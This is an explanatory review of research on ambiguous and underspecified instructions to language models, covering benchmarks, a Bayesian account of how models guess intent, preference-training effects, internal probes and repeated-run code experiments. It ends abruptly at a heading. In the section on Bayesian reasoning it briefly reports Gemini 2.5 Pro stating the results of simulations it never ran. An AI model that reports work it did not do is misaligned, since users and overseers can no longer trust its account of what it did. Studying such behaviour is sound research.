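# Ambiguous instructions to language models: why outputs miss what the user meant, and how far added instructions help

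## What makes a task instruction ambiguous?

A language model can follow an instruction correctly and still produce something the user did not want, often because the instruction was ambiguous. An ambiguous instruction permits both outputs the user would accept and outputs the user would not, and contains nothing to distinguish them. *AmbigNLG* (Niwa and Iso, 2024) gives an example in which the instruction is to summarize a British rail news article in one sentence. According to the article, members of two rail unions will strike for six days from 9 January, and the operator, Southern, will run no trains during that time. Bus companies are ready to send vehicles, government officials have been talking to the coach industry, and there are reported plans for soldiers to drive buses. A sentence about the cancelled trains would be a fair summary, and one about the soldiers might be just acceptable.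 The summary treated as correct in the dataset is instead that dozens of bus and coach firms have offered vehicles to replace the trains.

The models are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further, on example tasks and human preferences, to carry out instructions written in ordinary language. The prompt is the text the model receives, here the instruction and the article. The sentence about the bus firms is a reference text, one human-written output that a test uses as a stand-in for what the user wanted. To steer a model towards it, Niwa and Iso append to the instruction a sentence naming the main theme: "Provision of alternative transport during a train drivers' strike".

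### Valid and desired outputs

Niwa and Iso define the problem with two sets. Take an instruction I and an input text x, such as the strike article. The valid outputs, V, are all the texts that satisfy I as written when a model applies it to x. The desired outputs, D, are the valid outputs that also match what the user meant, so that

D ⊆ V.

Things go wrong when the model's output lies in V but outside D. If V and D coincide, the instruction is unambiguous for x.

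Under this definition, whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the input x and on the user, so nobody can tell by reading the instruction alone. A request for a one-sentence summary may be clear for an article with a single theme, but it is ambiguous for this one. If an editor would take any accurate sentence about the strike, the request is clear, because every valid output is also a desired one. The same request is ambiguous when it comes from someone compiling a bulletin for stranded commuters, who would want only some of those sentences.

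The definition assumes that every output the user wants (D) also follows the instruction (V), so it doesn't cover some failures. For example, a user might ask for one sentence but would have been happier with three, in which case the desired outputs break the instruction. Disobedience is a separate problem from ambiguity. If a model writes a four-sentence summary when asked for one sentence, its output is outside V.

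In practice, nobody can write out either set. Niwa and Iso use the reference text in place of D and aim to refine the instruction so that the output moves closer to that text. One text is a poor substitute for everything a user would have accepted, but it makes it possible to measure whether the output has improved.

### Double meanings, missing requirements and mere rewording

A question can be ambiguous because its wording has two meanings. "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could be about a football team or a baseball team. A question can also leave out necessary information, as when someone asks a phone "what's the capital?" without naming a country. Both examples appear in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, which sorts unclear questions into four types. In the two subtler types, the question doesn't specify a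 perspective (did the First World War "break out" in the political or the military sense?) or a standard, as in a request for the best smartwatches of 2023.

Underspecified questions turn up even in tests with fixed answers. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a language model to find them in four well-known test sets. It flagged about 16% of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53% of FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. These percentages are rough, since the model's labels matched expert labels on only 77% of a smaller, hand-checked set.

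Researchers do not agree on what to call these gaps. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, uses "ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete answer, and "underspecification" for requests that nobody can fulfil without further information. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses "underspecification" more broadly, for any prompt that omits an essential requirement and so leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. In its example, a developer's prompt for a trip-advice chatbot sets the task, asks for a friendly tone and rules out handling bookings, but does not mention visas. A user who asks for a seven-day itinerary for China in July may or may not get a reminder about entry requirements, and the itinerary is complete either way. The broader sense suits text generation better, because a model can still write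 a summary when the prompt does not specify a theme.

Niwa and Iso's two sets cover both double meanings and omissions, since either can make V larger than D. Omissions are harder to notice. Competing readings are present in the request itself, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out, but nothing in the request shows that information is missing. A model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer with full confidence.

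Ambiguous wording and missing information may also differ in how much harm they do. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks for AI agents, which are models that do multi-step work with software tools. Each task had a complete version, versions with ambiguous wording and versions with something missing. For example, one task asked for a file's line count, its ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information named the file but didn't say what to produce. Over 20,160 runs, missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguous wording did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent might do. Part of the difference arose because agents that stopped to ask the user a question got no reply. Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that if those questions were answered, missing goals would do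 less damage than ambiguous ones, but the ranking for constraints would hardly change.

A model is sensitive to rewording when its output changes with the phrasing, spacing or order of a request whose substance stays the same. This differs from ambiguity because V and D stay the same, so the fault lies with the model rather than the instruction. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, distinguishes this "prompt sensitivity" from "specification fragility", which covers failures on requests that are incomplete, implicit or slightly ambiguous.

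Sensitivity to wording is hard to measure separately from the effect of a missing task description. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten wordings each of two kinds of prompt. The minimal prompts contained no instruction, while the fuller ones named the task and the permitted labels. On multiple-choice questions, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning averaged 44% accuracy with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14 points across the ten wordings. With the fuller prompts, it averaged 57% and the deviation fell to 0.6 points. Most of the apparent sensitivity to wording in this case therefore came from the missing task description. That is not always so. On a dataset of news articles to sort by topic, the fuller prompts scored lower than the minimal ones.

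### AmbiBench: guessing the intended task

Niwa and Iso took the term "task ambiguity" from earlier work on classification. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built AmbiBench, a test that uses short sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon". The task is to label each sentence X or Y. This sentence mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and either feature could decide the label. AmbiBench has six such features, in three pairs. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish task ambiguity from an unclear input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task of saying who "her" refers to is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to answer.

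In one experiment, people and models saw two sentences whose labels could be explained by either of two features, then had to label a third sentence for which the two features implied different labels. Some received an instruction that named the deciding feature. Others received the same instruction with the words "category withheld" in place of the feature, and people and many of the models then scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. The exception was negation, which people got right every time without being told. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback, came close. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model without that training did poorly, as did smaller models with it.

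Another experiment never revealed the feature and instead supplied up to twenty labelled examples. This time text-davinci-002 beat the human participants. Only 16 people were tested on each feature, and some may have been tired by the twentieth sentence, so the comparison is weak evidence about human ability in general. Every model also fell well short of an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples single out one feature and makes no mistakes after that.

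Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of a command that creates online storage for a named person. Both people had Japanese names, and both commands placed the storage in Japan. The prompt didn't specify whether the region should depend on the name. For a third person with a non-Japanese name, such as Margaret Richards, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another. It chose another far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. The model is long obsolete, but a user could still easily miss such a change in a long command full of other settings.

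### Six kinds of missing information

An AmbiBench instruction has one gap, which a single word or phrase fills, but an instruction to write a summary or a story can leave many things open at once. To list the kinds of ambiguity, Niwa and Iso surveyed the literature on text-generation systems and then read 100 randomly chosen examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of 1,616 language tasks with written instructions. Each example consisted of an instruction, an input and an output, and the 100 examples totaled nearly 24,000 words. Niwa and Iso found 484 ambiguous points, almost five per example, and identified six main kinds. For each kind, they wrote a template sentence with blanks to append to the original instruction. The last column of the table shows how the blanks might be filled for the instruction "Write a summary about climate change".

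| Kind | What the instruction leaves open | Template sentence | Example of a filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The situation or background knowledge | "Additional context: ___" | The main factors of climate change are natural phenomena and human activities. |
| Keywords | Which words the output must include | "Include ___ in your response." | global warming |
| Length | How long the output should be | "Answer with ___ words." | 10 to 20 |
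| Planning | The structure of the text | "Please generate the output based on the following outline:", then a numbered list of topics | first a short definition, then the causes |
| Style | The manner of writing | "Write in a ___ style." | persuasive |
| Theme | The main subject | "Primarily discuss the following theme: ___" | the impact of human activities |

The instruction for the strike article lacks a theme. An instruction can also leave the planning open even when the content is fixed. Another one in the collection asks for all of the data about a restaurant, the Golden Palace, to be written in fluent English. The Golden Palace is a coffee shop in the city centre that serves Indian food at moderate prices and has a customer rating of 3 out of 5. Every valid output contains these facts, but the instruction doesn't specify their order. The added outline puts the description and location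 first, then the rating and prices.

Context differs from the other five kinds because it gives the model background facts, while the others describe the output. It is therefore closest to the narrow sense of underspecification in *LHAW*, in which the model lacks something it needs to do the task at all. The kinds also overlap. An instruction to include "global warming" partly indicates the theme, and an outline that lists causes determines part of the content as well as the order.

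The list is also incomplete, as Niwa and Iso acknowledge. Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three applications and grouped them more coarsely, into content, style and format. Some of these requirements are conditional, such as the visa reminder, which applies only to trips abroad, and none of the six templates has a natural place for a condition. The count of 484 also comes from readers who could see the finished output. A user still typing an instruction has no output to help them notice what they left out.

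### Scoring an output against a reference text

To find out whether an added sentence brings the output closer to the reference text, Niwa and Iso use two scores. ROUGE-L is the older. It depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For an output of m words and a reference text of n words,

precision P = LCS / m

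recall R = LCS / n

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × LCS / (m + n).

F1 runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for identical texts.

Suppose the reference text is "buses will replace trains during the strike" (7 words) and the model writes "trains will stop during the strike" (6 words). The longest common subsequence is "will during the strike", which has 4 words. "Trains" appears in both sentences but can't be included, because it comes before "will" in one and after it in the other. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/7, and F1 is 8/13, or 0.62. The output gets this score even though it misses the point of the reference text by not mentioning buses. An output can also make the right point and score 0, as "Coach firms offer cover while drivers walk out" does, because it shares no words with the reference text.

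BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word in its context, instead of requiring exact matches. This means "coach" can earn some credit against "buses".

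## Why does a model produce something valid that the user did not want?

A model can't write a summary without choosing what the summary is about, so whatever an instruction leaves open gets settled anyway. One way to describe this is as a guess about the user's unstated intention. Let x be the input, I the instruction and y the output, and let z be a reading, meaning one complete interpretation of what the user wants. Then

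p(y | x, I) = Σ_z p(z | x, I) p(y | x, z).

Here p(z | x, I) is the weight the model gives to a reading z, given the input x and the instruction I, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that it writes y under that reading. The sum runs over all the readings. When the instruction doesn't determine which reading is meant, the one with the most weight is the default.

### A worked example

Suppose the secretary of a school's board of governors gives a model a meeting transcript and types "Summarize this meeting". The table lists three readings of this instruction, with invented weights, and shows how the weights change when the secretary adds "Include the deadline for each action".

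| Reading | Weight before | Likelihood of the added sentence | Weight × likelihood | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overview of the discussion | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| The decisions, and who must carry them out | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| A short notice for parents | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The secretary wants a summary of the decisions. Suppose the model carries out each reading perfectly, so that every output is a valid summary of the meeting. If it samples a reading in proportion to the original weights, it picks the wrong reading 70% of the time. If it always takes the most likely reading, it always writes an overview, which is not what the secretary wants.

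Always writing an overview can still be a sensible policy. If the weights match what people who type this instruction mean, an overview satisfies 60% of them, while sampling an interpretation by weight satisfies only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. The overview is the best single guess, but the other 40% of users won't get what they meant, however often they try again.

The added sentence works through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each weight is multiplied by a likelihood, which is the probability that a user with that reading in mind would have added the sentence. Dividing by the total makes the new weights sum to 1. For the decisions, this gives

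(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.06 + 0.27 + 0.01) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79.

With the added sentence, sampling a reading misses 21% of the time, and taking the most likely reading never misses. The effect of an added sentence depends only on how much more likely one kind of user is to write it than another. The overview started out twice as likely as the decisions, so for the decisions to overtake it, someone who wants them must be more than twice as likely to write the sentence as someone who wants the overview. For the notice for parents to overtake the overview, that ratio must be more than six to one. A request to "be accurate" doesn't change the odds, because all three kinds of user are equally likely to make it.

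This is an idealization, because a language model produces text piece by piece, and its design doesn't require it to list the possible readings and assign a number to each. Readings also overlap. For example, an overview that ends with the decisions might suit the secretary well enough.

### Do models really infer intentions this way?

The formula has the same form as one in an influential account of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Documents tend to stick to one kind of content. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict well, a model has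 to infer the kind of document, a hidden variable that Xie and colleagues call a concept. A prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was" points to the same concept, so the model continues with "Polish". Its prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by each one's probability given the prompt.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial documents generated by hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and emit a word at each step. Let θ* be the concept behind the examples and θ a rival. After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of θ relative to θ* by

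exp(n · r_n(θ)),

where r_n(θ) is the log of the ratio p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*), divided by n. If the concepts are different enough, r_n(θ) approaches a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially, and the model's predictions become as good as possible. "Different enough" means that the difference outweighs the error that arises because a string of unrelated examples doesn't look like an ordinary document. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that θ* was among the concepts in it. Experiments on a small synthetic dataset agreed with the theory, as accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples.

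The guarantee concerns what happens as examples accumulate, so it barely applies to a prompt like "Summarize this meeting", which contains none. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. The result still suggests that prior weights decide the outcome when the prompt contains little evidence.

Later tests of the account have given mixed results. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property, a requirement that applies to data whose order carries no information, such as patients' results in a drug trial. Suppose a model predicts the next patient's result, then invents results for several more patients and predicts again. Averaged over many repetitions, the prediction should stay the same, because invented data adds no knowledge.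 In synthetic experiments with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the property held over short runs of invented data, but predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Other experiments suggest that models update roughly correctly on evidence but start from the wrong expectations. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked models to predict flips of biased coins. The models often began with a skewed expectation, then revised it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Showing them a sequence of flips also influenced their predictions more than stating the coin's bias. If the same holds for text tasks, a few examples of the desired output may shift a model's reading more than an added instruction would.

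Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied behaviour that a model strongly resists by default. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers from personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely its next answer was to fit the persona. The probability typically barely moved at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. A Bayesian model produces this S-shaped curve, because

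log odds after the examples = log odds before + evidence from the examples,

and a behaviour with very low initial odds needs a lot of evidence before anything visible happens. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with behaviour in conditions left out of the fitting. To get this fit, Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Under plain Bayesian updating on independent examples it would grow in proportion.

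Much also depends on whether a model reasons, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and gave models the prior probability of each, the rules linking proteins to experimental results, and the results themselves. Without reasoning, every model gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, the newer models computed nearly exact answers when the problem had a formula. On a harder version without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it did well once it could execute code. The models in this study were given a list of hypotheses, whereas a model that receives "Summarize this meeting" has to come up with the possible readings and their weights itself. The mixture formula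 therefore predicts the direction in which an added instruction will shift a model better than it predicts the size of the shift.

### Where default readings come from

Prior weights may decide the outcome when an instruction is terse. These weights have four main possible sources, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Pretraining text.** In the theory of Xie and colleagues, a concept's prior weight is its frequency in the pretraining documents. By extension, if most summaries on the web are overviews, a model will take "summarize" to mean an overview. This proposed explanation of default readings is plausible, and the skewed expectations in the coin experiments are consistent with it, but neither study varied how often a reading occurred in the training text and then checked how the model interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

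Frequency in text may also be a poor guide to what people consider normal, because people seldom mention the obvious. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people in the United States and five families of models how likely various events were, such as someone meaning it when they thank their boss, or being in tears. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Of the 28 combinations of model and questioning method they tested, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 on both the typical and the unusual events. The questions were about everyday events, not instructions, so they bear only indirectly on default readings, but the results suggest that a model's idea of the normal case can differ from its user's.

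Instruction tuning trains a model on short instructions paired with accepted answers. Each answer includes choices that the instruction left open, but not the reasons for them. A model trained on enough of these pairs could learn the dataset writers' habits as if they were part of the instruction.

Experiments support the mechanism behind this idea. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is the measure that came to 46% above for the three readings of the secretary's instruction. They compared four small instruction-tuned models with people who had answered the same survey questions. In three of the models, answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After further training on enough of the human answers, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.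 On programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

This kind of training pulls a model's outputs towards the mix of answers in the data, so it doesn't narrow them by itself. If the writers of a dataset nearly always filled a gap in an instruction the same way, the model should learn to do so too. Skobelev and colleagues did not run that experiment with terse instructions, so applying their result to default readings is an inference.

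**Preference training.** After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model on people's choices between alternative outputs. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the resulting loss of variety to "typicality bias". As Skobelev and colleagues summarize the evidence, raters tend to favour the output that a pretrained model already considers more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. The effect on the final model follows from the formula for the ideal result of preference training,

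π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the model before this training, r is the reward learned from raters, and β sets how strongly the training discourages departures from π_ref. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref(y | x). For outputs of equal quality, the formula then reduces to

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β).

Because the exponent is greater than 1, probable outputs become more probable and the rest become less so. If each of the secretary's three readings has a single output and α equals β, the exponent is 2. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The secretary wants the second reading, which loses a third of its weight even though no rater judged it to be worse.

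Experiments have shown both the raters' bias and some of the narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues review work by Kirk and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference on a test of following instructions. It is less clear that biased raters are the main cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to the preference data rather than to the algorithm alone, but Skobelev and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by GX-Chen and colleagues that common reward structures can concentrate outputs even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Variety is also different from interpretation, since a model could write ten differently worded overviews of the governors' meeting or the same list of decisions ten times.

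Someone who rates replies one at a time sees a finished answer immediately, but the benefit of a clarifying question appears only later in the conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi address this by training models on simulated later turns. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that most of the ten older models they tested could usually identify ambiguous questions when asked to, but hardly ever raised the ambiguity when simply asked for an answer. They similarly suggest that training had not rewarded the models for raising it, though they did not vary the reward to test this. Many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so they were less able to recognise ambiguity than the first result implies.

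### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can look for signs of ambiguity in the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from those numbers. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished questions that were missing a detail from questions that were not, with 91% to 97% accuracy. Much of the signal came from one to three neurons, the individual units of the network.

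Zhang and colleagues then altered the activity of those neurons while the models responded to ambiguous questions that they had previously always answered. With three neurons changed, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer or asked for clarification on 52% of the questions in one dataset. Changing the single neuron in Gemma 7B had this effect on only 13% of them.

The probes may have learned to detect the amount of detail in a question rather than its ambiguity, because the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with a detail added. For example, "the All-Star game" became "the NBA All-Star game". To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran neuron-based probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which they took to be mostly clear, and the probes labelled 89% to 98.5% of them as clear. This is evidence against such a simple cue, but it isn't conclusive, since some TriviaQA questions are also underspecified.

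A signal that a question is ambiguous does not reveal what the user meant. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used probes to look for the intention itself in six open models from four families. In the test messages, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. The preceding sentence shows whether they want recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism ("Be blunt"), and the final words are identical either way. The probes identified the intention perfectly, even with phrasings they had not been trained on, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. The intention was just as readable in two of the models before instruction tuning. When the message only implied the wish, by mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio, the probes still reached 87% to 95%, although the wording itself revealed more about the intention in that test.

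The models did not always act on the user's intention. When people wanted recognition, three of the six models avoided offering unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon raised the lower three to between 85% and 98% by adding a direction related to the intention to the models' internal activity. Models therefore produce some unwanted outputs even when the prompt contains enough evidence of the user's intention and the model has registered it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar gap in games, where models' internal beliefs in early rounds followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs they stated.

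A model may also process omissions differently from double meanings. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after replacing pairs of words with single invented words. "Structalade" replaced "structure" and "marmelade", so it had two unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaced "papaya" and "mango", so it was a vague word for a fruit. In the models' internal activity, context separated the two meanings of words like "structalade" but left words like "papango" vague. The models were tiny and the study tested single words, so the result may not carry over to full instructions, such as a request for a summary. Still, it is a reason not to apply the mixture formula literally to omissions. A model may leave a missing requirement unresolved until it reaches a point in its output where it has to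 choose, rather than select one complete reading at the start.

### Why a more capable model can still miss

The mixture formula separates two things that a better model might improve. One is p(y | x, z), the model's skill at the task under a given reading. Suppose the model that samples a reading for the secretary's meeting succeeds on 80% of attempts, whichever reading it adopts. It has a 30% chance of sampling the reading the secretary meant, so it satisfies her 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time. Perfect skill would raise that only to 30%, because the chance of sampling the right reading would stay the same.

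Su and Cardie found a similar pattern in an experiment on factual questions. When they supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, so the gap widened from 8 points to 12. They suggest that "missing intent rather than missing knowledge" limits accuracy on the ambiguous questions.

A model could also improve p(z | x, I), its guess about what the user means. A more capable model may make better use of clues in the input or earlier in the conversation. Kwon's results offer some support, since the 14-billion-parameter model respected the wish for recognition more often than the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in the same family. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because a 7-billion-parameter model from another family did better still.

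Greater knowledge can also reveal more ambiguity than it removes. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film has one answer to give and can't notice the ambiguity. Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models tended to know more of the valid answers to such questions. That makes them better able to list the alternatives or ask which film the user has in mind. If nothing in the conversation indicates which film that is, the user still has to supply the missing fact.

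## Does an ambiguous instruction make outputs vary, or fix them on one wrong reading?

A simple way to look for ambiguity is to run the same instruction several times and compare the outputs. If the instruction has several readings, the model might adopt different ones on different runs, and the outputs would disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) points out that several programming tools rely on this. One of them, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from one description and asks the user a question only if the programs behave differently.

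Repeated outputs are more likely to differ when the model spreads its weight more evenly over the readings. In the example of the governors' meeting, the overview had a weight of 0.6. If the model samples readings by weight, the chance that ten runs all produce an overview is 0.6^10, or 0.6%, so the ambiguity would almost certainly show in the outputs. With a weight of 0.98, the chance would be 0.98^10, or 82%, and the secretary would probably see ten overviews. The instruction is equally ambiguous in both cases, because the secretary wants the decisions but hasn't asked for them.

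### Requirements left out of a prompt

Yang and colleagues used their lists of 20 requirements to measure how models handle requirements that a prompt omits. The three tasks were explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, and the requirements included opening with a high-level summary and mentioning what a package contains. Some requirements came from published prompts. GPT-4o proposed the others, and Yang and colleagues kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important.

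They then built 20 prompts per task, each stating ten of the 20 requirements, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A Python script or a language model checked each output against all 20 requirements, including the ten its prompt left out. A human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of these checks.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so in 70.7% of cases for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it might affect a trip. Meeting an unstated requirement doesn't prove that the model worked out what the developer wanted, because the output may just reflect the model's habits. For example, a model that always opens with a summary will do so even for a developer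 who doesn't want one.

The rate at which outputs met unstated requirements also varied more from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between requirements, such as explaining code to a beginner while also describing its dependencies. When Yang and colleagues excluded conflicting requirements, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and over 7 for unstated ones.

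Model updates had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce skimmable text. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no reason to test for it.

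These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still miss many unstated requirements. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in only 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so regressions of this kind did not end with GPT-4o.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested agents on software and research tasks in which the user did not know all of the requirements. In their running example, a shop's payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module to retry them. The shop's records show the payments had usually gone through, so a simple retry charges customers twice. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 points lower with partial instructions than with complete ones.

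These results aren't directly comparable with the 41.1%. The partial instructions in Liu and colleagues' tasks covered at most two of the five requirements, and an agent failed if it missed any of them. Yang and colleagues scored each requirement separately.

### Semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis studied repeated runs of a single prompt. They used programming tasks because programs, unlike summaries, can be compared by running them. Their method generates programs one at a time and runs each on the same test inputs. Programs that return the same result for every input go into one cluster, which counts as one reading of the task. Generation stops when a second cluster appears, or after ten programs. If all ten fall into one cluster, they call the result semantic collapse. Collapse is harmless if the shared reading is the one the user meant; otherwise, they call it detrimental.

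One example is task 294 in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The task is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types, without specifying what "maximum" means when the list contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests require the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 4.5 and "cat", its functions would return 4.5 instead of 3.

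In their main experiment, Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on versions of 378 MBPP tasks that Papadakis and others had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory for an earlier study. They measured inconsistency as the probability that two programs for the same task give different results on a random test input. The flawed descriptions raised this probability by a factor of 2.79 on average, as one would expect if ambiguity produces disagreement.

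But in 50% to 73% of the flawed MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way. With 25 programs, the range was 24% to 62%. The programs all shared the same wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, compared with 10% to 11% of tasks with the original descriptions, or up to 16% by another figure in the same paper.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini, including two other benchmarks with details removed. The last column is the third divided by the second.

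| Tasks | Ten programs agreed | Ten programs agreed and were wrong | Share of agreements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

Programs that agree are more likely to be right, but agreement can still be a weak guide. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, a single program from GPT-4.1-mini was right 36% of the time, and when ten programs agreed, they were right 54% of the time. Agreement was far more reliable on HumanEval, where the descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that supply some of the missing details.

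Results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, probably reflect difficulty more than ambiguity, since the models agreed on wrong programs about as often with the original descriptions as with the underspecified ones. Removing details can even help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli and colleagues (2026) found 54 LiveCodeBench cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed with the full description but succeeded after they removed a constraint. In some of them, a limit on input size had led the model to attempt a faster but buggy method.

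When programs fail their tests in the same way, the measure can't distinguish a misreading of the task from a mistake in carrying out the right reading. The flaws in the descriptions were also artificial. Task 294 shows that real descriptions can have the same effect, but not how often they do.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, come closer to separating misreading from lack of skill. They asked models to write code for predicting risk, sending each prompt 30 times. In one setting, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. Some children in the past records were investigated and received services, which may have lowered their risk. Code that learns from all of the records without adjusting for this does not predict the risk without an investigation.

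With no hint about the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 replies and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30. Three other recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, did so in 3 of 90 replies combined. When Zhang and Coston added a plain description of how interventions affect outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the five models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 replies across child welfare, healthcare and employment. The models evidently already had the skill, but without the description, most of them chose the same unsuitable target almost every time.

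### Questions triggered by disagreement

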